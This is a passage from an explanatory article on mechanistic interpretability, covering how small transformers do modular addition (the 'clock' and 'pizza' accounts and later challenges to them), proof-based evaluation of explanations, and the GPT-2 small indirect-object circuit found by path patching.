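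Neither method accounts for most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned to add had cleanly circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of those networks' methods for later work.

### How faulty circles combine into a right answer

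Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. It gets 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in its embedding, and 91.4% with all three. Model B, the clock, still gets 100% when its embedding is cut down to three circles.

Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on any of these circles. In perfect arithmetic, the pizza formula would therefore give the right answer every time, even with a single circle. A trained network only approximates the formula, however, and its errors can swamp a small lead. Numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite at frequency 17, where the right answer leads by just 0.00015. The other two circles place the same numbers closer together, which makes the factor larger:

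| Difference between the numbers | Factor at frequency 17 | Factor at frequency 3 | Factor at frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

If the three circles count equally, the lead for numbers that differ by 26 rises to 0.07, almost 500 times what frequency 17 gives alone. Part of the increase comes from the larger factors, and the rest from combining several frequencies, which helps the clock in the same way. He et al. compare the process to a majority vote among neurons, each biased in a different way.

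Model A also has a companion circle for each main one, with twice the frequency. Doubling the frequency brings opposite numbers together. On the 12-hour dial, 1 moves to 2, and 7 moves to 14, which is also 2. Their midpoint is now on the rim, and directly across from it is 8, the right answer. The output weights read the companion with a minus sign, so it adds

−cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c))

to the score of c. This helps the right answer most when the numbers are opposite, which is where the main circle fails.

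Model A gets every sum right with all six circles. Removing the companions lowers its accuracy only to 99.7%, well above the 91.4% for the three main circles alone, presumably because the removal leaves the rest of the embedding in place. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that companions matter more early in training and that weight decay later prunes them. In another constant-attention network, examined early in training, removing one companion circle cut accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

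### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The pizza method needs the MLP to double an angle, and Zhong and colleagues confirmed that it does. In one network, they listed the weights of the 44 neurons that serve one circle and showed that the neurons' combined output closely follows a cosine of twice the angle. This leaves open why so many different neurons add up to such a clean wave. *Modular addition without black-boxes* answers that question for 512-neuron transformers with constant attention, also trained modulo 59. The study concentrates on one network, with key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

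Nearly all of this network's neurons respond mainly to one frequency and affect the logits mainly at the same frequency. Each neuron's input is a wave with its own phase φ, a shift along the circle. The neuron's effect on the logits is also a wave, and its phase is almost exactly 2φ. Leaving aside the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which all neurons of one frequency share, a neuron adds

width × ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ)

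to the logit of c. The width stands for the overall size of the neuron's weights.

This product is the area of a rectangle. If φ runs along the horizontal axis, each neuron contributes a rectangle at its own phase, with a height given by the last two terms. The phases cover the whole circle, so the rectangles together approximate the area under a curve, and that area has an exact formula:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π

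The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. The formula works because ReLU cuts off the lower half of a wave, leaving a signal that contains a weaker wave of twice the frequency. Multiplying by a wave with phase 2φ and adding over all phases keeps the doubled wave and cancels everything else. This explains, at least for the pizza network, how the MLP does its computation, which the analysis of the clock network left unexplained. Each neuron only applies ReLU to its input, and the doubling comes from the sum over many phases.

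The sum over the actual neurons differs from the exact integral by 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The researchers had to try all the inputs to measure this. They also wanted to calculate a limit on the error using only the weights, in a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons.

Their argument relies on the curve's slope, which never exceeds 2, so the curve can't differ much from a rectangle's height within that rectangle's narrow width. Adding up the largest possible deviations, plus an allowance for phases that aren't exactly doubled, gives a single limit that holds for every a, b and c.

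| Frequency | Actual error | Provable limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Replacing the integral with zero, which requires no knowledge of the MLP, would give an error of 1. All four limits are below 1, so the explanation provides some information about every input. But the limits are 11 to 16 times the actual errors, because they are calculated as if every rectangle erred in the same direction. In the real network, excess rectangle area in some places partly cancels shortfalls nearby, and the study found no efficient way to calculate by how much. The integral therefore explains why the neurons produce roughly the right wave, but not why they come within 5% of it.

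The limits also leave out smaller contributions, such as the one from the path that bypasses the MLP, so they don't prove that the network adds correctly.

### Why the complete network resembles a clock

When the researchers fitted both formulas to the complete logits of this pizza network, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance (an R² of 0.98) and the pizza formula explained 86%.

They resolved the puzzle by looking separately at the two halves of ReLU, |x|/2 and x/2. With only the absolute-value half, the order reverses, with the pizza formula explaining 99% and the clock formula 85%. Something that passes through the linear half must therefore make the complete network look like a clock.

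The cause is a second, weaker frequency in each neuron's input, almost always twice the main one. Neurons for frequency 12 also respond to 24, and those for 22 also respond to 44, which is the same frequency as 15 modulo 59. The phases of these extra waves line up so that together they add a multiple of −cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c)) to the logits. This is the same correction that Model A's companion circles supply.

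Suppose the correction on the 12-hour dial has a strength of 0.3, a value chosen for illustration. The right answer's score then falls from 0.97 to 0.71 for 2 and 3, stays at 0.71 for 1 and 4, and rises from 0.26 to 0.52 for 12 and 5. For 1 and 7, it rises from 0 to 0.30, so this sum no longer fails. The scores now depend much less on the difference between the two numbers, which makes them more like the clock's scores, which don't depend on it at all. A close fit to the clock formula therefore doesn't show that a network multiplies sines and cosines as the clock does.

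Of the study's 151 networks, 100 fit the integral account under a strict test, which requires every neuron to have the same main frequency in its input and output, except neurons whose largest component is a constant. In another 27, fewer than ten neurons fail this test. The remaining 24 fit less well.

In 78 of the 100 networks, the output phases closely followed twice the input phases at every key frequency. The researchers also tested whether the phases were evenly spread. A network passed if the average gap between neighbouring phases was larger than the standard deviation of the gaps. Only 54 networks passed, although the test is lenient, since the gaps between randomly scattered points would have a standard deviation about equal to their average. Even so, the sum of rectangles was usually accurate. Of the 358 key frequencies across the 100 networks, 295 (82%) had all measured errors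 below 0.1.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

The provable limits apply an idea from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which proposes judging an explanation by how much it shortens a proof that the network performs well. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this proof is long and requires no understanding of the network. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. A good explanation makes it possible to prove a high accuracy in few steps.

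Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers without MLPs, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copy the number they attend to. The researchers constructed 102 kinds of proof that use more or less of this explanation. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
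|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into three paths and check each by brute force | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the attention pattern | about 2 million | 70.2% |

A proof that relies on more understanding of the network is shorter but gives a weaker guarantee, because the explanation leaves out details that the network uses. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same kind, the accuracy guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fit the explanation better, meaning those whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. The relationship is loose, and even in the clearest case, closeness to the pattern explained only 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

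They describe such a proof as a harsh form of ablation, in which the unexplained parts take whatever values would do the most damage, so even small ones can ruin the result. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the attention head's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became useless.

Researchers disagree about whether a loose guarantee reveals a lack of understanding. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that funded this work, argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to allow for every accidental interaction between parts, and it is very hard to prove that such interactions have no hidden pattern. ARC prefers "heuristic explanations", which assume there is no further pattern until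 someone points one out. It proposes to score them by counting, in bits, how many coincidences the explanation contains and how surprising the network's behaviour remains given the explanation. For the network that finds the largest number, ARC's heuristic estimates came much closer to the real accuracy than the proofs did.

On this view, the difference between 5% and 70% in the pizza network may overstate how much is left to explain. At frequency 12, the spacing between phases is almost as uneven as it would be for randomly scattered points. Some of the cancellation among the rectangles may therefore come from ordinary averaging over more than a hundred neurons, without any further mechanism.

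*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. The proofs worked for a large fraction of the networks. The failed proofs were also useful, because many of the networks where they failed turned out not to follow the proposed explanation. A good average fit might not have revealed this, because it doesn't cover every input as a proof does.

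Researchers have had to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main barrier to using them on larger models. ARC's own standard is also hard to meet. In its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, the largest network that ARC considers more or less fully understood has 32 parameters, and substantial work on one with 432 had fallen short. The pizza network's MLP alone has about 131,000 weights.

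## Whether the clock and the pizza are two algorithms or one

Zhong and colleagues presented the clock and the pizza as different algorithms for the same task. Their result became a standard counterexample to universality, the idea that networks trained on similar data arrive at similar internal solutions. Two 2025 papers by overlapping groups, mostly at McGill University and Mila, challenged that result. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues) argues that all these networks follow one abstract procedure. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues) goes further and argues that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally in training. The first claim is compatible with nearly everything Zhong and colleagues measured, but the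 second contradicts their account of what attention does in the clock network.

### Adding by remainders

The proposed common procedure is an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem applies when the modulus is a product of factors that share no divisor greater than 1, such as 12 = 3 × 4. In this example, a number's remainders when divided by 3 and by 4 determine its remainder when divided by 12.

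On the 12-hour dial, 8 + 9 is 17, which is 5. To get this from remainders, first divide by 3: 8 leaves 2 and 9 leaves 0, so the sum leaves 2. The hours that leave 2 are 2, 5, 8 and 11. Then divide by 4: 8 leaves 0 and 9 leaves 1, so the sum leaves 1. The hours that leave 1 are 1, 5 and 9. Only 5 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that all leave the same remainder.

Waves can pick out cosets. At frequency 4, the hours 2, 5, 8 and 11 all land on mark 8 of the dial, and at frequency 3, the hours 1, 5 and 9 all land on mark 3. If a network scored each hour by adding two cosines, one at each frequency and peaking at these marks, 5 would score 2 and no other hour would score more than 1.

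The moduli 59 and 113 are prime, so they have no such factors, and no two numbers share a mark. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a set of numbers that land on neighbouring marks. Modulo 113 at frequency 14, the number 17 lands on mark 12, and every step of 8 moves one mark along the dial, so 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 form an approximate coset. At frequency 35, the nearest neighbours of 17 are 59 and 88. In the approximate procedure, neurons at each frequency favour the approximate coset around the answer, and the network outputs the number most favoured across all frequencies.

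The analogy is looser than the name suggests. In the ordinary theorem, neither remainder alone determines the answer, whereas with a prime modulus a single frequency already distinguishes every number, and the other frequencies only increase the right answer's lead. The definition also sets no limit on the size of an approximate coset, which can include half of all the numbers or more. Any wave is positive over an unbroken half of the dial, so a neuron that responds to its inputs in a wave meets the definition automatically. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that all sinusoidal functions do, so the claim that needs evidence is that the neurons respond in waves.

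A composite modulus gives a fairer test of the link to the theorem. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks with such a modulus to use exact cosets. They trained 5,000 networks to add modulo 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11, and frequencies that pick out exact cosets did appear more often than others. But many networks learned only one such frequency alongside several that fit no exact coset, and the neurons for both kinds looked alike. The researchers therefore turned to approximate cosets.

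### Neurons that add two waves

In their "simple neuron" model, a first-layer neuron receives one wave in a and one in b, with the same frequency but possibly different phases:

input to the neuron = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

The neuron's effect on the logits is a wave in c with phase φ + ψ. If φ and ψ are equal, the phase is 2φ, which is the doubling seen in the pizza network. Swaroop found the same rule for the phases in networks without attention, although the input weights of those networks looked more like square waves, which jump between two values, than smooth waves.

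McCracken and colleagues tested the model on transformers and on attention-free networks with one to four layers, over a grid of learning rates and weight decays. In the attention-free networks, replacing the inputs of all neurons in all layers with fitted waves kept test accuracy at 100% for a large share of the settings. In transformers, the simple model fits well only in the first layer, and fitting later layers also requires waves in a + b.

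This can be consistent with the work of Nanda and colleagues, who needed products of sines and cosines to describe first-layer neurons. They fitted the neurons' activity after ReLU, while the later researchers fitted the input before it, and ReLU turns a sum of two waves into something that contains products.

The same analysis explains some of the strange embeddings that Zhong and colleagues had set aside. Researchers plot an embedding along two of its principal components, the directions in which it varies most. McCracken and colleagues found that the plot is a circle when both components have the same frequency and a more complicated curve when their frequencies differ, so an odd-looking plot need not mean an unfamiliar method. However, this can't fully explain the low share of circular networks. Zhong and colleagues computed that share with a score that checks each component separately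 for a single clean frequency, so two clean waves of different frequencies would have passed.

### Why a few frequencies are enough

The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. Suppose the frequencies are random. At each one, a given wrong answer has about a one-in-five chance of landing within a tenth of a turn of the right answer. Modulo 113, there are 112 wrong answers. On average, 0.9 of them stay that close at all of three frequencies, 0.18 at all of four, and 0.04 at all of five. Each extra frequency rules out about four-fifths of the remaining wrong answers, so a modulus five times as large needs only about one more frequency.

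McCracken and colleagues derive a formula from a similar argument. If the frequencies are random and equally strong, the right answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, when the number of frequencies m satisfies

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) ÷ (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, this reduces to m > ln n. The natural logarithm of 113 is 4.7, so five frequencies should be enough, which is the number Nanda and colleagues found. But the formula gives a lead of only 0.78, while those five frequencies produce a lead of 2.41 if weighted equally. The derivation is heuristic because it replaces each cosine with an approximation accurate only near its peak.

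Trained networks follow the predicted curve closely for moduli from single digits to several thousand, with either kind of attention. The exception is networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learn every available frequency, as the network He and colleagues studied did. Adding an embedding or a second layer sharply reduces the number of frequencies learned, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

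None of this is evidence for or against a difference between the clock and the pizza, because the argument concerns how frequencies combine at the output, and both methods combine them by adding scores.

### Disc or torus

To compare the methods inside the network, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole. They asked what shape the 3,481 input pairs modulo 59 form in the group's combined activity before ReLU. For simple neurons, the answer depends on the phases. If each neuron's two phases are equal, its input can be rewritten as

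cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The brackets are the same for every neuron in the group and equal twice the coordinates of the midpoint of a and b. However many neurons there are, together they encode only the midpoint, so the input pairs fill a disc, which is the pizza's representation.

If the phases differ independently, the group carries four quantities: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for a and another for b. Each pair has its own point on the torus, but some pairs share a point on the disc, such as (1, 7) and (2, 8) on the 12-hour dial. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together maps the torus onto the disc.

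The theorem behind these two outcomes assumes that the neurons are simple, that the two phases have the same distribution, and that training spreads the phases over a continuous range. These assumptions rule out the clock's representation, in which the first layer receives cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). The first assumption is enough to do so by itself, because a wave in a plus a wave in b is never a wave in a + b. The argument against the clock therefore depends on how closely real neurons fit the simple model.

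Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Zhong and colleagues' two published trained networks, Model A (the pizza) and Model B (the clock), and examined one group in each. In both groups, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the input pairs formed nearly identical discs. A network without attention that received the two vectors side by side produced a torus instead, with about 25% of the variance in each of four directions.

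They then looked at where neurons peak in a larger sample. The appendices report 703 networks for each of four architectures, but the main text gives 703 as the total. A neuron with equal phases responds most strongly when a = b. All neurons peak there in networks that add the two vectors directly, and most peak near there in both kinds of transformer. In the side-by-side networks, the peaks are scattered over all pairs. They also counted holes in the shapes from 100 networks for each depth, since a disc has none and a torus has several, and again found mostly discs in the first layer of both transformers.

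To compare whole populations of networks, they used maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when the distributions are identical. They applied it to the neurons' peaks and to the two measures from 2023. The table gives the distances from transformers with ordinary attention, the supposed clocks:

| Compared with | Where neurons peak | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
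|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers with constant attention | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Networks that add the vectors | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Networks with vectors side by side | 0.17 | 1.10 | 1.24 |

The supposed clocks are closest to the supposed pizzas in every column. The two are nearly the same in the position of their peaks, but in gradient symmetricity they are almost two-thirds as far apart as the clocks and the side-by-side networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two transformers are very close under all measures, yet they call the difference in gradient symmetricity "very strong". Their claim that neither of the 2023 measures separates the two kinds in every case is better supported.

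Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report some multiplication of the kind the clock needs. In transformers with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons combine the simple sum of waves with a wave in a + b. They describe attention here as a weak nonlinearity, too weak to supply such waves to every neuron. This supports the conclusion that attention does some of the multiplying, but much less than Zhong and colleagues supposed, rather than the stronger conclusion that there are no clocks. The experiments also did not include the modulo-113 network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, where the attention patterns of two heads supply products.

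### The evidence from the outputs

Model A and Model B still differ in their logits. When Zhong and colleagues reduced each embedding to a single circle, Model A's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts. Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The intact Model B has a distance irrelevance of 0.85, so the difference between the numbers accounts for at most 28% of the variance in the right answer's logit (one minus the square of 0.85). Model B's outputs are therefore much closer to a clock's than to a pizza's, though they may not match a clock's exactly.

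Sager and colleagues found networks with more clock-like outputs while testing how the learning rule, the way training turns errors into weight changes, affects the solution. Their networks add modulo 31 and have two hidden layers of 256 neurons. In the main comparison, every run scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on distance irrelevance, so the difference between the two numbers being added explains at most 5% of the variance. Adding pizza terms to a clock-type formula for the logits raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 on artificial pizza logits and 0.001 on random noise.

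That is strong evidence against pizza-like outputs in these networks, but it doesn't support the original account of the clock. Zhong and colleagues called attention's ability to multiply crucial to the clock, yet these networks, which have the most clock-like outputs in this debate, have no attention. They receive the two numbers side by side, the arrangement in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus. A torus doesn't weaken opposite pairs, so the scores need not depend on the difference between the numbers.

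A disc in the first layer can also lead to clock-like outputs. Weak extra waves had this effect in the pizza network from *Modular addition without black-boxes*, where the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits. McCracken and colleagues also saw weak secondary frequencies in transformers with ordinary attention, and these frequencies faded as the networks became wider. Model B may rely on such waves, on some multiplication by attention, or on both. The disc isn't enough to tell which, even at 99% of the variance, because the remaining 1% corresponds to a tenth of the activity's typical size, which could be enough to change the pattern of the logits.

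A low figure for variance explained can also mislead. In the networks that Sager and colleagues trained with a standard learning rule, a clock-type formula explained only 57% of the variance in the logits, yet the formula alone got every unseen sum right. The unexplained part of the logits differed a good deal between training runs, so there was little sign of a second method that the networks shared. Because a near-perfect fit to the outputs was also compatible with the wrong mechanism, researchers had to look at the networks' intermediate steps to identify the algorithm.

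### When two networks run the same algorithm

Much of the remaining disagreement is about which layer defines the method. Zhong and colleagues say they identify the pizza by its output pattern, the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, not by the circuit that computes it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues identify it by the disc in the first layer. Model B is a pizza only by the second definition. The challengers nearly say this in a related abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, which describes both kinds of transformer as having pizza neurons in the first layer and clock interactions in later layers and the logits.

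The other source of disagreement is how finely to distinguish algorithms. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract procedure to breadth-first search, which explores a network of points by visiting all the neighbours of one point before moving further out. Programmers can store the points in different data structures and still call it breadth-first search. McCracken and colleagues likewise treat the clock and the pizza as two implementations of one algorithm, while accepting that the circuits can be very different.

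Computer scientists have the same difficulty with ordinary programs. Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, treats an algorithm as a class of programs that are essentially the same, and calls the choice of what counts as the same subjective. At one extreme, every program is its own algorithm. At the other, all programs that compute the same function are one algorithm, so quicksort and mergesort, two standard ways of sorting a list, would be the same. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), doubt that experts would always agree on whether two programs share an algorithm. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, a name used for both an ancient and a modern version. Given 21 and 6, the ancient version subtracts 6 from 21 three times to reach 3, while the modern version divides 21 by 6 once and keeps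 the remainder, 3.

The claims about modular addition fall at different points on this scale. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all the architectures compute one map, from a torus to a circle, through different intermediate shapes. This claim is close to the coarse extreme, because once a network places each number on a circle, the pair (a, b) is a point on a torus, and mapping that point to a position for a + b is the task itself. The approximate remainder procedure is somewhat more specific, since a network that had memorized every sum would not follow it. The clock and the pizza are more specific again, because they differ in which information about the two numbers the first layer keeps.

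Sager and colleagues draw a still finer distinction, between an algorithm and the neurons that carry it out. They say that all their networks that generalized use the same algorithm. With the standard rule, the computation used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, and this rose to 254 when every neuron got a learning signal of the same size. The networks trained with the standard rule could lose 62% of those neurons, starting with those with the weakest outgoing weights, before test accuracy fell below 90%, compared with 20% for the others. They also learned subtraction in 640 epochs, while the others took 1,540. Networks that share an algorithm by this standard can still respond very differently to damage and retraining.

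One can measure how far apart two programs are instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its title with an earlier paper by Blass and colleagues, proposes a distance based on chains of changes that turn one program into another without altering what it computes. Sun and Toneva compare networks by the similarity of their internal representations, without describing either algorithm. For modular addition, the result would depend on the layer, because Models A and B look almost identical in the first layer's input but clearly different in the logits.

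The right level of detail also depends on what one wants to predict. The intact networks give the same answers, so the abstract procedure is enough to predict those, but not which sums will fail when only one circle is left. Predicting the failures requires knowing how the scores depend on the difference between the two numbers, which Zhong and colleagues used to distinguish the clock from the pizza.

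## How GPT-2 small picks out the indirect object

The addition networks learned only one task, whereas GPT-2 small learned to predict the next word of ordinary text, and choosing between Mary and John is a tiny part of what its 144 attention heads do. Nanda and colleagues could look for sines and cosines in the addition networks' weights. Wang and colleagues had no such formula, so they started from the model's choice of name and traced it back through the network, one group of heads at a time.

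### The task

Each sentence names two people, then repeats the name of one, the subject, and stops just before the name of the other, the indirect object. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object.

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates for such sentences and filled them with common places and objects and with names from a list of 100 English first names. In two templates, one person says something to the other instead of giving something. The indirect object is the first name in some sentences and the second in others. Every name is a single token, so swapping one name for another doesn't shift the positions of the other tokens.

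GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of these sentences. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. But the right name's average probability was only 49%, and most of the rest went to words that are neither name. The logit difference compares only the two names, so the circuit explains how GPT-2 small chooses between them but not why it predicts a name at all.

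Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit follows their three-step rule, which in this example means listing the names Mary, John and John, dropping John because that name is repeated, and outputting "Mary".

### The route through the heads

Each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. How much a head attends from one position to an earlier one depends on how well the query at the later position matches the key at the earlier one. The value is the information the head moves. A head in an earlier layer can affect one in a later layer by changing the later head's queries or keys, which determine where it attends, or its values, which determine what it moves.

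Researchers number heads by layer and then by place within the layer, starting from zero, so head 9.6 is in the tenth layer. In the example sentence, the main heads work as follows:

| Kind of head | Heads | Position where they act | Position they attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
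| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |

The previous-token heads store information at "went" that the word before it was "John". At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John", while the induction heads attend to "went" because the information stored there matches "John". In other text, induction heads help predict that a sequence will repeat, so after a second "John" they would raise the score of "went". In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John".

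All of this information is now at the second "John", but the network predicts the next word at "to". The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) move the information there and change the queries of the name mover heads. The name mover heads then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", which receives 59% of their attention on average. They copy the name they attend to, which raises the logit of "Mary".

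The circuit has ten more heads at the final position. Two are negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and eight are backup name mover heads, which take over when the main ones are missing.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backward from the output. They introduced path patching for this purpose, which measures the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver, such as the queries of the name mover heads. Ordinary activation patching wouldn't have been enough, because changing one head also changes everything that depends on it. If the logit difference falls, the experimenter knows that the head matters but not which later parts use its output.

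Each test uses two sentences from the same template. One is an ordinary sentence from the task. The other has three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Laura gave a drink to". Its grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so it has no single right answer. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on both sentences and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the ordinary sentence again, with the sender's output taken from the three-name sentence and every other head held at its original output. Record what the receiver would now get.
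3. Run the ordinary sentence once more, give the receiver this recorded input, and let everything after it respond normally.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the unaltered network, and average the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 stops them from passing on the sender's influence. But the MLP layers between sender and receiver can still change, so an effect counted as direct may run through them.

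As with ablation, the result depends on what replaces the original output. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives an example from another GPT-2 task, in which the next word should be a number. Corrupting heads 5.6 and 6.1 with noise made the model less likely to predict a number, but replacing their outputs with those from a text containing a different number had no effect. These two heads seem to affect whether the model predicts a number, but not which number.

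### Working back from the output

The first receiver was the residual stream at "to" after the last layer, which the network uses to calculate its logits. Only a few late heads had a large direct effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, while patching the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised it.

Wang and colleagues then checked that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy names. The more these heads attended to a name, the more their output favoured it, with a correlation above 0.81. They also used the weights to calculate what each head would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

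The next step was to find what directs the name mover heads to "Mary". The search focused on their queries at "to", because their values only determine what they copy and their keys at "Mary" were unlikely to explain this. GPT-2 small passes information only forwards through a sentence, so nothing at the first two names can depend on which of them is repeated later. Path patching identified four heads that affect the queries, called the S-inhibition heads. When the paths from all four heads carried information from the three-name sentences, the name mover heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

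The same procedure identified heads 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 when the receivers were the values of the S-inhibition heads, and three more, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, when the receivers were their keys. When the receivers were the keys of the induction heads, it identified heads 2.2 and 4.11.

Most of these early heads behave the same way outside the task. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the preceding token more than any other heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to the earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after that copy. Head 0.10 did not stand out, although it does attend to earlier copies of names in ordinary text.

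These tests give stronger evidence for where the heads attend than for what they write. Wang and colleagues did not examine the weights to see whether the duplicate-token heads copy positions, and they did not work out how the induction heads supply a position.

### The position signal and the token signal

The S-inhibition heads could steer attention away from the first "John" by signaling either which name to avoid, wherever it occurs (a token signal), or which position to avoid, whatever name is there (a position signal). In an ordinary sentence, both signals lead to the same result.

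To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the S-inhibition heads on altered sentences and patched their outputs into the original run. Swapping the first two names in the example gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still John, but it now comes first, so the token signal stays the same and the position signal reverses. Replacing Mary and John throughout with Anna and Peter keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant. Combining such changes gave six cases, with these logit differences:

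| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone makes GPT-2 small favour "John" on average, whereas reversing the token signal alone leaves "Mary" ahead. Wang and colleagues summarize the results with a formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

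The position variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one. The token variable is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. The position signal has an estimated effect more than twice that of the token signal.

The formula underestimates the measured value in all six cases, by 0.14 to 0.45. Adding a constant of 0.28 brings every prediction within 0.2 of the measurement. A small part of the preference for "Mary" may therefore not depend on either signal, at least in the form these heads carry.

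The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the position information in their outputs lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering it in the S-inhibition heads did. Changing only the repeated name had less than 8% of that effect. The token signal presumably comes from the second "John", since the S-inhibition heads attend to it.

### Which side of "and"

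Wang and colleagues did not determine what the position signal consists of. Patching in outputs from sentences with longer openings barely changed the logit difference, from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal does not depend on how far into the text the names occur. They expected it to encode mainly the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) later found otherwise in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used a second network to rewrite the output of each attention layer as a sum of a few recognizable features. They then removed the features of layer 5 one at a time and found three that clearly contributed to the logit difference. All three respond to a repeated name, depending on whether it first appeared before or after "and", which suggested that the signal records the name's position relative to "and".

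They tested the idea by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other sentences. Those sentences had different names, extra text at the start, and extra text between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". GPT-2 small kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where setting those outputs to zero counts as 0%. When the other sentences differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", it kept 43%.

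The 93% is strong evidence against distance as the main component, because the replacement sentences had different distances. The 43% shows that the word "and" matters, but some of the signal remains without it. "Alongside" may partly serve the same function, or these layers may carry other useful information. The original experiments could not have revealed the role of "and", because all 15 templates use it to join the two names.

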